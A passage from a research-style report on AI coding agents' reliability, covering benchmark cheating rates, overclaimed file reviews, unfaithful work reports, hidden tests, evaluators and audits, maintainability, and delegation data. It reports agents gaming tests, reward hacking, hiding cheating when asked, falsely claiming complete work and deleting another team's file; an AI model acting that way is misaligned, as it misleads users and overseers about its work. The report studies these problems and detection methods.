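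Longer runs also give agents more attempts to raise a visible score. In an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include with SpecBench, agents tried to speed up code for graphics processors. A visible test timed each piece of code alone, and a hidden test timed it inside a full program. The gap between success on the two tests grew from 26 percentage points after 10 steps to 58 after 100. In SpecBench itself, more steps did not consistently widen the gap, and the effect depended on the agent and on how the harness chose which version to keep.

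The effects of task length and difficulty are hard to separate in this evidence. METR's longest tasks are also among its hardest, and an agent may cheat on a task of any length because it cannot find a legitimate solution.

### Differences between models

Some models cheat far less than others. Gray Swan, a safety company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports how often agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the scenarios use 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. The table also includes rates for the Claude models and Grok from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

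| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Some of the strongest models have low cheating rates, which is good evidence that a capable agent need not cheat often. The range among Google's models, from 8.0% to 62.8%, suggests that the developer and general training method don't fully explain the differences.

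Faisal explains that Gray Swan's definition covers fooling a scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. A user would want to know about that, but it isn't the kind of cheating METR looked for in apparent successes, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

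A low rate of cheating on one benchmark doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. In SWE-Marathon, Claude Opus 4.7 almost never submitted a deliberate bypass. Yet MIRI cites a METR finding that the previous version, Opus 4.6, attempted to reward hack in about 80% of its runs on an early version of MirrorCode. We can't tell from these two results whether the newer model behaved much better or the tasks made the difference. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026).

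Users complain about other problems more often than cheating. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. A language model labeled 6.0% of them as reward hacking and 1.2% as tampering with tests, compared with 43.4% as overeagerness. Gaming may be a small part of the trouble people have with agents, but the reports are unverified and leave out any cheating that users didn't notice.

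### Reports of work that never happened

An agent can also mislead its user on a job that has no tests. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models file-review jobs, such as checking a billing service for security faults or a set of mathematical proofs for errors. The files in each job fit within every model's context window, and the prompt asked the agent to explain the scope of its review.

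The researchers compared each final report with the record of what the agent had read. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file. By this lenient standard, agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The final report was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs. The agent falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8% of them and did not mention the gap in another 27.5%.

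Every model misled its user in more than half of its incomplete runs, either by falsely claiming a full review or by not mentioning that the review was incomplete. Claude Opus 5 made the false claim in 59% of its incomplete runs and admitted the review was incomplete in the rest. Grok 4.6 made a false claim in only 10% but didn't mention the missing work in another 66%. A benchmark that counted only false claims would have made Grok look much more honest than it was.

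The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had read every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their users knew that some files still needed checking.

Requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to subagents helped them cover more files but didn't make them more honest about what they had missed. Across six models, agents failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of the delegated reviews that remained incomplete.

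Smyth and colleagues used only five scenarios, and they chose large, spread-out collections of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. Their percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how often agents mislead people in everyday work.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) give a better estimate in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, using real conversations between programmers and agents. They checked 435 work reports, each from a different session, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. One author labeled the reports and another verified the labels. The unsupported claims went beyond what the agent's record could support, so some of them may have been true.

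They separately studied claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Overstated success was by far the most common problem, appearing in 69% of the claims they could classify. In one case, an agent told a user, without checking, that its code change ensured certain database tables would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent's code had discarded every instruction for creating the tables because each one began with a comment.

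Dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's time. These figures exclude the time users spent reading and thinking, and any harm from false claims that nobody challenged.

### How training can encourage false success

Reinforcement learning can reward any trick that passes a test. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark on which it raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. Developers may also have a model or a person grade an agent's final message, and if the grader cannot see what the agent did, a convincing report can score as high as real work.

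Suppose an agent tries twice to review 40 files and stops after 30 each time. In the first attempt, it claims to have reviewed them all, and the grader scores it 1. In the second, it admits the gap and scores 0.6. The average is 0.8, so training makes the false report more likely and the honest one less likely, although the agent did the same amount of work in both attempts.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that an agent could also learn to overclaim without ever being rewarded for a false report. If the training tasks were short enough that the agent always finished them, it could have learned either to complete the work or merely to say that it had. Its behavior would look the same in both cases until it met a task too long or tedious to finish. This would help explain why overclaiming appears on long jobs, but they did not test either explanation.

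OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 partly to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. Yet the later GPT-5.6 models in Smyth and colleagues' study were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The training may not have generalized from impossible tasks to tedious ones, or other training may have outweighed it. The GPT-6.2 models' low rates on Gray Swan's tracker are more encouraging, but that benchmark measures cheating, not whether an agent admits to unfinished work.

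### Hidden tests

Hidden tests can catch both honest mistakes and most attempts to game the visible tests. In the billing example, both the good-faith function and the one with stored answers would fail the two-month test. But hidden tests check only the finished code, so they cannot show whether an agent truthfully reported how it did the work.

Someone also has to write the tests and make sure they check only what the request asked for. Desai and colleagues point out that hiding every test on a long task may force the person who writes the task to give overly specific instructions, since the agent would lack the feedback programmers normally use. A hidden test also becomes much less useful once the agent learns what it checks. If the owner of the billing program tells the agent that the program fails for 31 March, the agent can correct the result for that date without fixing the general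 fault.

Strong protection is possible but expensive. SWE-Marathon's defenses stopped every bypass its audit found, but a single attempt at the benchmark can cost hundreds of dollars, and a full round costs tens of thousands. SpecBench's experiments cost about $39,000 in model fees.

### Separate evaluators

Asking an agent to look for its own shortcuts has had mixed results. In Zhao and colleagues' earlier study, agents periodically reviewed their work for signs of gaming. On graphics code, the reviews cut the share of improvements that failed in realistic use from 79% to about 60% in the best settings. On a set of algorithm problems, that share rose from 44% to 65% when agents reviewed their work after every improvement in the visible score.

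A separate evaluator does better when it can read the full record of a run. In Cuadron and Gupta's study, models that judged finished code did little better than guessing. Yang and colleagues' detector, built on GPT-6 Astra, had the easier task of comparing each claim in a report with what the agent had done. It scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 13 percentage points lower when simply prompted to find unfaithful claims. The researchers designed the detector and labeled the reports used to test it, so it may do less well elsewhere.

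This kind of check requires extra model calls, and it can confirm only that a report matches the record. An agent that accurately reports "both tests pass" will satisfy the evaluator even if the payment function is wrong. Evaluators also miss some deliberate cheating. GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of the reward hacks in a collection that Zhao and colleagues cite.

Some checks need no judgment from a model. For example, a short program can compare the files an agent opened with those it was asked to read. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in tasks so that software can reliably detect when an agent uses one. This makes models easier to compare, but it cannot catch the use of shortcuts that nobody planted.

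### Human audits

People can judge whether an unusual solution was legitimate, as METR's staff do with suspicious successes. But reading long runs takes time, so auditors often use software to choose which ones to examine. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm every case of successful cheating that its review tool found in a set of past runs. These checks guard against false positives, but NIST acknowledges that the tool may have missed other cases.

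Random audits don't depend on the tool, and they work well when cheating is common. If 16% of successful runs are illegitimate and an auditor can always recognize them, a random sample of 20 has a 97% chance of including at least one. If only 0.8% are illegitimate, the chance falls to 15%, and the auditor would have to read about 370 runs to have a 95% chance of finding one.

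## Whether the code stands up to review and later changes

Code that passes every hidden test may still not be accepted into its project. In most large projects, a programmer or agent submits a change as a pull request, and a maintainer reads it and either merges it into the main version or asks for revisions.

Maintainers look for qualities that tests rarely measure. New code should fit the project's design and follow its conventions for naming, layout and error messages. It should be readable and come with documentation that explains how to use it. It should also avoid duplicating existing logic, because anyone who changes one copy has to find and change the others.

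Some of these qualities are hard to measure. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared pull requests from five agents and from people. The median share of added code that was comments was 7.6% for Claude Code, 6.5% for GitHub's Copilot, and zero for Codex, Devin (another agent) and people, but these figures don't show whose code is easier to read.

### How a shortcut makes the next change harder

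Suppose the billing program's owner asks the agent to add 20% sales tax to every amount. Three files need the calculation, and the agent writes it separately in each:

```python
# invoices.py
total = price * 1.20

# reminders.py
total = price * 1.20

# refunds.py
total = price + price / 5
```

For a price of 100, all three files return 120, so the tests pass. A year later the tax rises to 21%. An agent in a new session searches for "1.20", corrects the first two files and updates their tests, but misses the third file, which calculates refunds. The refund code still returns 120 and its old test still expects 120, so every test passes while customers get refunds that are too small.

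If the first agent had written one function for adding tax and used it in all three files, the new rate would have required a single edit. The old refund test would have failed because the refund would have come to 121, and that failure would have shown that the test needed updating.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) examines how such shortcuts build up. The benchmark has 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages. At each stage, the agent starts a new conversation and extends the code it wrote earlier, without seeing any tests. One problem asks for a tool that searches Python files and later has to handle JavaScript, C++ and other languages. An agent that assumes Python throughout its first version has to rewrite much of it later. In one solution, one function had grown to 117 lines by the last stage, with a branch for each kind of search rule.

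They measured this concentration of complexity with a score they call structural erosion. Each function $f$ has a mass that depends on its number of independent paths, $C(f)$, and its number of lines, $L(f)$:

$$m(f) = C(f)\sqrt{L(f)}$$

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass in functions with more than ten paths. If a program has one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, and ten functions with 2 paths and 9 lines each, the large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have a mass of 60 in total, so the program's erosion is 77%. Average erosion for the 15 models tested ranged from 49% for GPT-5.5 to 76% for Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6.

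Erosion increased during 77% of the runs, and the share of duplicated or needlessly wordy code increased in about as many. Agents' code was twice as eroded as that of 473 open-source Python projects, whose code also deteriorated less often. But the comparison is loose, because people didn't write the same 36 programs under the same conditions.

No agent solved every stage of any problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing all the tests at 14.8% of stages, or 28.1% when tests from earlier stages are excluded. The average cost of a stage more than doubled between the start and end of a problem. The later stages may have been harder, so these results don't show that messy code caused the failures.

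### What maintainers rejected

In a March study, METR (2026) had four active maintainers review 296 patches (sets of code changes) that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. Most had passed the benchmark's tests. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and addressed issues in the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest.

The maintainers did not know whether a person or an agent had written each patch. They reviewed the patches much as they would in their own projects, but without the usual automatic checks. METR also told them not to penalize missing tests, which favored the agents.

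For comparison, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had originally merged, and accepted only 68% of them. To account for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model scores 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its patches. Even with this adjustment, the rejection rate for the agents' test-passing patches was roughly half. On average, models scored 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

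Some rejections were for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards. Others were for patches that broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported problem, faults that the tests had missed. GPT-5's patches had more quality problems than those of the Anthropic models, and most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

To check whether maintainers were rejecting nearly finished work over small details, METR counted a patch as successful if a maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met roughly that standard, but the agents' scores were still only about half as high as their test scores.

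METR also calculated from these results that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes based on test results and about 8 minutes based on maintainers' decisions. SWE-bench tasks don't vary enough in length to give precise horizons, but METR considers it well established that test results greatly overstate them.

METR does not conclude that agents can't write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, whereas people usually revise their work during review. The human patches were the finished versions, and the maintainers may have recognized some of them, both of which could make the agents look worse by comparison. METR also used only one harness and thinks better prompts could fix many of the quality problems. Its newest model dates from September 2025, so the study does not measure how often maintainers would reject patches from late-2026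 models.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports an earlier, smaller comparison in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its runs passed the maintainers' tests. METR's researchers read 15 of the submissions, only four of which had passed the tests, and judged that none of the 15 could be merged without further work. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems, and one had a fault in its main function.

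The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each of the four patches that had passed, about a third of the 1.3 hours that maintainers had averaged on the tasks. An unacceptable patch may therefore still save time, although METR calls the estimate very rough. Both projects had unusually high standards for documentation and testing, and some of the same code might have been acceptable in a small private program.

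### Whether agents' code is harder to build on

A maintainer's objections to style would matter less if agent code were just as easy to change later as human code. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested this with 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks. They removed the bodies of the functions that each task would later change, had an agent rewrite them, and kept only the rewrites that passed the same tests as the human originals. An agent then attempted the benchmark task twice, once on the human code and once on the agent's rewrite.

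Agents usually did worse on code written by agents than on code written by humans. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. Across the four models tested, success fell by an average of 4.1 points on bug fixes, 6.3 on new features and 8.2 on refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does). In the 454 cases where the two versions led to different results, agents did better on the human version 64% of the time. Each model attempted each version only once, so some of those differences are due to chance.

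Standard measures of complexity mostly failed to predict which version would do better. Small differences in input checking and error handling predicted this better. These may be differences in behavior that the first set of tests missed, in which case the agents' code was less correct as well as harder to change.

The disadvantage is smaller in newer models. Cuadron and Gupta found an average drop of one point on correct agent code, though three of the eleven models, including Claude Opus 5, dropped 3 to 4 points. Undetected mistakes did more harm as they accumulated. Depending on the model, agents completed 91% to 97% of requests when no earlier request was still failing, and 61% to 83% when three or more were. Projects that accumulate failures probably also have harder requests, which explains part of the difference.

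### Many changes to the same program

Several benchmarks test whether agents can keep changing a program without breaking it. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tests a single large change. The agent receives the notes for a project's next release and has to make all the changes in one round. The 48 tasks come from seven Python projects, and the developers' own changes covered 21 files on average.

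GPT-5.2 solved 23% of these tasks with the SWE-agent harness, compared with 73% on SWE-bench Verified. Le and colleagues report a best score of 25%, by GPT-5.4, but their results table shows 40% for GLM-4.7 with SWE-agent. GLM-4.7 solved only 4% with the OpenHands harness. With so few tasks, the margin of error for a score of 25% runs from 15% to 39%.

The size of the request is a better explanation for failures in SWE-EVO than the agents' own earlier work, which can't be the cause because the agents start from human code. The tasks that no agent solved combined about 15 pull requests on average, compared with fewer than two for the easiest tasks. A language model classified over 60% of GPT-5's failures as misreading or not following the release notes, though nobody checked its labels by hand.

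*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated requests. Each of its 26 tasks has 5 to 15 rounds, and the agent keeps the same files and conversation throughout. After each round, tests check the new request and all earlier ones that still apply. The attempt ends at the first failure, and the remaining rounds count as failed. Agents get four attempts at each task, and a round counts as passed if any attempt passes it.

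The average pass rate across 13 agents fell from 47% in round 1 to 21% in round 5 and 8% in round 10. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, finishing 42% of the tasks. When Shen and colleagues gave agents a correct version of all the earlier work, the pass rate stayed between 52% and 57% from round 3 to round 8. They conclude that much of the decline comes from problems in the agents' own earlier code.

The scoring rule makes this hard to confirm. An agent that fails round 3 also scores zero on rounds 4 and 5, which it never attempts, while an agent given correct earlier work gets a new chance each round. This would produce a gap even if the agents' earlier code did no harm, although the four attempts partly offset it. The pass rate also fell by about 18% of its value per round, both from round 1 to 5 and from round 5 to 10. This suggests the risk of failure in each round stayed roughly constant, though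 only the longer tasks have a tenth round.

In the early rounds, agents passed 43% of requests that added something, 32% of those that corrected earlier behavior and 25% of those that conflicted with an earlier request. Lost context may also have contributed to the failures. Agents scored about 50% on tasks that kept lasting requirements in project documents and 21% on the others, but only four tasks used such documents.

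*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the longest series of requests. It had agents build a server, a program that responds to other programs over a network, and then carry out 100 requests to change it, each combining five changes. It tested seven open-weight models in 20 such projects and stopped each project at the first failure that the agent could not repair.

Without test results, the best combination, GLM-5 in the mini-SWE-agent harness, passed 6.2 rounds on average. An agent with a constant 14% chance of failing each round, or about 3% per change, would pass about as many.

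Agents often failed by checking data too strictly or too loosely, for example by accepting an empty value that the instructions ruled out. Sobal and colleagues suspect that agents pay less attention to instructions as the conversation grows. They did not test this by varying the conversation's length separately. It may well happen in long projects, but most runs without feedback failed within a few rounds, when the program was still small.

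Agents got further when allowed up to ten repair attempts per round, but faults in how they worked with their harnesses became more common. Some models called tools while the harness was compacting their history, which caused an error and ended the run. Others tried to stop the server with a command so broad that it also shut down the harness.

### Whether agents can repair their work after review

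The maintainers in METR's study never sent their comments to the agents, which could presumably have fixed many of the faults they found. Reformatting a file or adding documentation is easy once someone asks, but redesigning a change is harder. None of these studies measured how many rejected patches an agent could make acceptable by responding to a maintainer's comments.

A review comment that identifies the fault should help an agent much more than a bare rejection, provided the agent understands it. The nearest evidence for this comes from failed tests. On StaminaBench, GLM-5 in the OpenCode harness passed 4.5 rounds with no feedback, 10.7 when it could make two repair attempts per round but learned only that the tests had failed, and 57 when it also saw the detailed error messages. Cuadron and Gupta's repair experiments showed the same pattern.

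*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reported less encouraging results for 12 models. In its 61 tasks, a simulated user tries the program, adds requirements and reports failures. The best model completed 72.1% of the tasks, but across all the models, only 15.4% of failed stages were fixed within two corrections. Stages that fail the first time are probably harder than average, and weaker models lower the overall figure. Still, a user who has to report the same fault three times loses much of the benefit of delegating the work.

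Asking for cleaner code from the start helps less over time. Orlanski and colleagues found that prompts about quality reduced duplicated and wordy code in the first version by up to a third, but the code then deteriorated just as quickly. The prompts also raised the cost of each stage by 12% on average and slightly reduced correctness. A separate clean-up after every few features might work better, because the agent would not be adding a feature at the same time. But in the study by Patel and colleagues, agents had the most trouble with refactoring when they had to build on agents' code.

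Some of these standards may matter less if agents do most of the maintenance, since an agent can read quickly and may not need the same documentation as a person. METR raised this possibility in 2025 but thought it somewhat unlikely, because good documentation and organization become more useful as a project grows. The tax example supports METR's view at least on duplication, since an agent can also miss a third copy of a calculation that is written differently.

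## Results in everyday work and large software projects

Most benchmarks leave out the time a maintainer spends reading an agent's patch before rejecting it. People who use agents at work also have to choose which tasks to hand over, step in when something looks wrong, and check the result. In 2026, AI companies began publishing how often agents finish the work their own staff give them. The success rates are much lower than some forecasters had expected based on benchmarks.

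### Delegated research at OpenAI

OpenAI estimated in November 2026 that its agents had completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff gave them in October without human help, up from 23% in March. These times are how long the tasks would take a person. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of jobs that involved writing the software that runs a finished model for its users.

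Everyday work has no scoring program, so OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. The classifier counted only tasks whose real outcome it could find. OpenAI then grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long each would take a person. The November figures come from an updated version of this method.

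Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes probably makes the agents look better than they are, since tasks with clear results tend to be easier. Counting only unaided successes makes them look worse. In the September data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, so if agents eventually succeeded at 60 out of 100 such tasks, they completed fewer than 30 without help. But researchers may intervene because they change their plans or get impatient, and some of those agents might have finished anyway.

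The September report also includes evidence that does not depend on a classifier. Researchers posted fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels. Attendance fell at several teams' regular help sessions, and one of those teams stopped holding them.

### How changes in delegation affect the trend

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents, which could raise or lower the success rate even if the agents stayed the same. Suppose agents succeed at OpenAI's rates of 79% on monitoring jobs and 25% on serving code. If an office delegates equal numbers of each, the overall success rate is 52%. If monitoring grows to 80% of the delegated tasks, the rate rises to 68%. OpenAI's researchers did use agents much more for monitoring between January and August, so this shift may explain some of the improvement.

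Delegation can also hide progress, because people trust better agents with harder work and the success rate then falls or stays level. The September report describes researchers handing over longer and more demanding tasks during the year. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found the same trend among OpenAI's customers. The share of individual Codex users who had submitted at least one task estimated to take a human more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

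Grouping tasks by length removes only part of the problem, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. OpenAI would have to run its March and October agents on the same tasks to isolate the improvement in the agents. Still, success at least doubled in both length groups while benchmark results were also rising fast, and better choices by researchers are unlikely to explain all of the increase.

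### Naam's case against extrapolated horizons

Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that influential forecasts of AI progress are badly wrong. METR could not measure the strongest models precisely with its older tasks, so some commentators estimate a model's horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. For September 1, 2026, this method gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal work and 177 times the horizon in Google's, which implies 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The Google figure comes from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a document in which the developer describes the model's abilities and limits.

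Naam thinks this is because benchmark designers need tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, so they choose clear-cut problems and leave out the messier problems found in real work. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict.

OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check of the 12-minute figure. If every task in a group is assigned the same length, the midpoint of the group's range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 hours for one group and 5.7 hours for the other), one can fit METR's curve through the two rates and read off the time horizons.

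| Month in 2026 | Success, 2–4 hours | Success, 4–8 hours | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 min | 13 min |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2 h 13 min | 16 min |

Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the shortest task in either group. But the October result is close to Naam's. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is not much slower than on METR's benchmark. The 80% horizon grew by less than a third. The table suggests that growth can differ so much between the two levels because agents improved a great deal on work they had usually failed, without becoming much more dependable on short jobs.

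### Objections to Naam's comparison

Part of the 133-fold gap comes from comparing different models. The 26.7-hour figure is for the best model available on September 1, which OpenAI's or Google's staff were not necessarily using. When Naam matches the models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41, about a quarter of what they were. If the internal horizon is 12 minutes in both comparisons, the matched benchmark horizon is about 6.6 hours. That figure is still inferred from ECI. The longest 80% horizon that METR had measured by April was about three hours, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

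Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, which its published data can neither confirm nor rule out. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that Anthropic reports the share of its AI research that Claude "led", meaning that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. It can't be converted into a horizon because it counts supervised work and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

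Some delegated tasks may also be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to find the bug behind a poor result when there is no bug, or to speed up code that is already as fast as it can be. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks at every length were impossible, the same curve fitted to the rest would have an 80% horizon of 34 minutes instead of 16. If 30% were impossible, it would be 77 minutes. The 80% horizon is particularly sensitive to impossible tasks because an agent can't reach 80% success if more than a fifth of its tasks have no solution.

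The comparison also depends on who would otherwise do the tasks. METR's horizons are based on the time a newcomer to the project would need, which may be 5 to 18 times as long as a regular maintainer would take. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who already know its code, a task that takes one of them 12 minutes might take a newcomer between 1 and 3.5 hours. That adjustment alone would reduce Naam's 33-fold gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold. However, OpenAI's September report doesn't specify how well the person in its estimates knows the code.

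Naam is right that an extrapolated 80% horizon is a poor guide to what work an office can hand to AI without supervision. But the title of the article, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is stronger than the data justify. METR's chart can be accurate about self-contained tasks with clear scoring and still be wrong about everything else people do, and METR has been adding messier tasks. The objections include several ordinary reasons for a gap this large, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

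### Rewriting Bun

In May 2026, when OpenAI's agents were probably still failing at most tasks of two to four hours, agents running Claude translated Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser and includes a package manager, a test runner and other tools for programmers. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the translation took 11 days with one engineer supervising. Sumner, who created Bun, did much of the work with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. The account comes from the company that sells the model, since Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

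The purpose was to reduce crashes. Willison (2026) quotes Sumner complaining that he went to sleep worried about them. Bun's programmers managed some of its memory by hand and left the rest to a garbage collector, which automatically frees memory that is no longer in use. Mistakes in combining the two can make a program use memory that has already been freed. Rust's compiler rejects many such errors before the program runs.

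According to *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026), the work began with a porting guide, an analysis of lifetimes and a trial on three files, rather than a single request to rewrite everything. A lifetime is the period during which a piece of memory remains valid. Rust requires programmers to make many lifetimes explicit, whereas Zig leaves them to the programmer's judgment, so the port required working them out from the old code. A trial on a few files takes little effort and can reveal mistakes in a guide before hundreds of agents repeat them.

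Agents then got feedback from the compiler. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, which reconstructs the work from Bun's version history, counts about 3,000 commits between May 4 and 6. During those days, the agents worked through 96 crates, the separate units that make up a large Rust program, and had to get each one to compile. According to the paper, a background program kept running the compiler, and agents working in parallel read the errors from a shared log. Later, groups of agents repeated jobs such as a security review until they met a stated goal.

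devtake's *Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust* reported at the time that the Rust version passed 99.8% of Bun's test suite by May 9, after six days. Its count of 960,000 lines is much higher than Sumner's. Sumner said then that there was a "very high" chance all the new code would be discarded. If the whole port took 11 days, nearly half of that time came after almost all the tests were passing.

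### Why the port was possible

The agents that ported Bun could compare their program with a working one, as the agents on MirrorCode could, and they could also read the original's source code. Bun was far larger than most of the new features that agents failed to build on LoLBench, so size alone can't explain those failures.

The existing tests also helped because tests that operate a program from the outside don't depend on the language it's written in, so developers can reuse them after a port. The people who wrote Bun's tests had also spent years recording which details mattered to its users.

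A port is also easy to divide among agents. One agent can translate a file without waiting for another to settle a design question, as long as both follow the same guide. A port is therefore more like METR's example of a thousand separate mathematics problems than like a long debugging job, although the agents still had to make the pieces work together at the end.

One engineer could not have checked the result by reading it, since 535,000 lines would take 1,070 hours, or about 27 working weeks, even at a brisk 500 lines an hour. The engineer had to supervise mostly by writing the guide, judging the trial, choosing the checks and deciding what to do about failures, which required knowing Bun well. The same agents might have done much worse with an engineer new to the project, and a project with poor tests would have had no quick substitute for reading the code.

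After the port, Claude Code began using the Rust version of Bun. On July 19, Willison (2026) found that version, Bun 1.4.0, in Claude Code on an ordinary computer and concluded that it was running on millions of devices. At that point it was available in Bun's own releases only as "canary", the early version for testers. Two months without a conspicuous failure is good evidence that the parts of Bun that Claude Code uses work reliably. It is weaker evidence for the parts that other programmers rely on, and it doesn't show how easy the Rust code will be to change in a few years.

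Smaller ports need less preparation. In late 2025, Willison used Codex with GPT-5.2 to move JustHTML, a program that interprets web pages, from Python to JavaScript in four and a half hours. Emil Stenström had built the Python version with coding agents that checked their work against html5lib-tests, a large existing set of tests with correct answers for such programs. Stenström's agents had no old program to translate, so their results suggest that good tests can sometimes take the place of one.

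### Whether agents make developers faster

To measure how AI affects everyday programming, METR ran randomized trials in which experienced open-source developers worked on tasks from their own projects, with AI allowed on only some of the tasks. Its 2025 trial found that developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The models dated from early 2025, before most of the growth in agents' abilities, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

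In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that in late 2025, developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI (margin of error: 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

METR believes the true time saving was larger than measured, because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the rest. The average saving is 20%, but if the developer withholds two of those four, the measured saving falls to 12.5%. The trial also assumed that developers work on one task at a time, but METR says many now run agents on several at once, so the time from start to finish no longer measures the work each task took.

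TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, looked for signs of this selection in the tasks that remained. The overall saving was 6%, but it was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would help substantially. The developer who benefited most saved an estimated 25%. Developers can evidently tell to some extent which tasks suit AI. This supports METR's worry that they withheld the most suitable ones, but their predictions were far too unreliable to replace a trial.

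METR's newest experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compares two models and has no group working without AI. In this pilot from November, METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone gets the same task, participants can't hold back tasks that are well suited to AI. However, the result covers only a single task with a clear score.

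### From faster coding to more useful work

A large saving on coding can produce a much smaller gain in finished work, because people also have to choose problems, wait for experiments and talk to colleagues. In a July note about researchers at Anthropic, METR (2026) uses a formula from economics to estimate the difference. With $s$ as the share of time that a researcher spent on coding before AI, and $g$ as the speed-up in coding, the gain in total output is

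$$U = \left[s\,g^{\sigma-1} + (1-s)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

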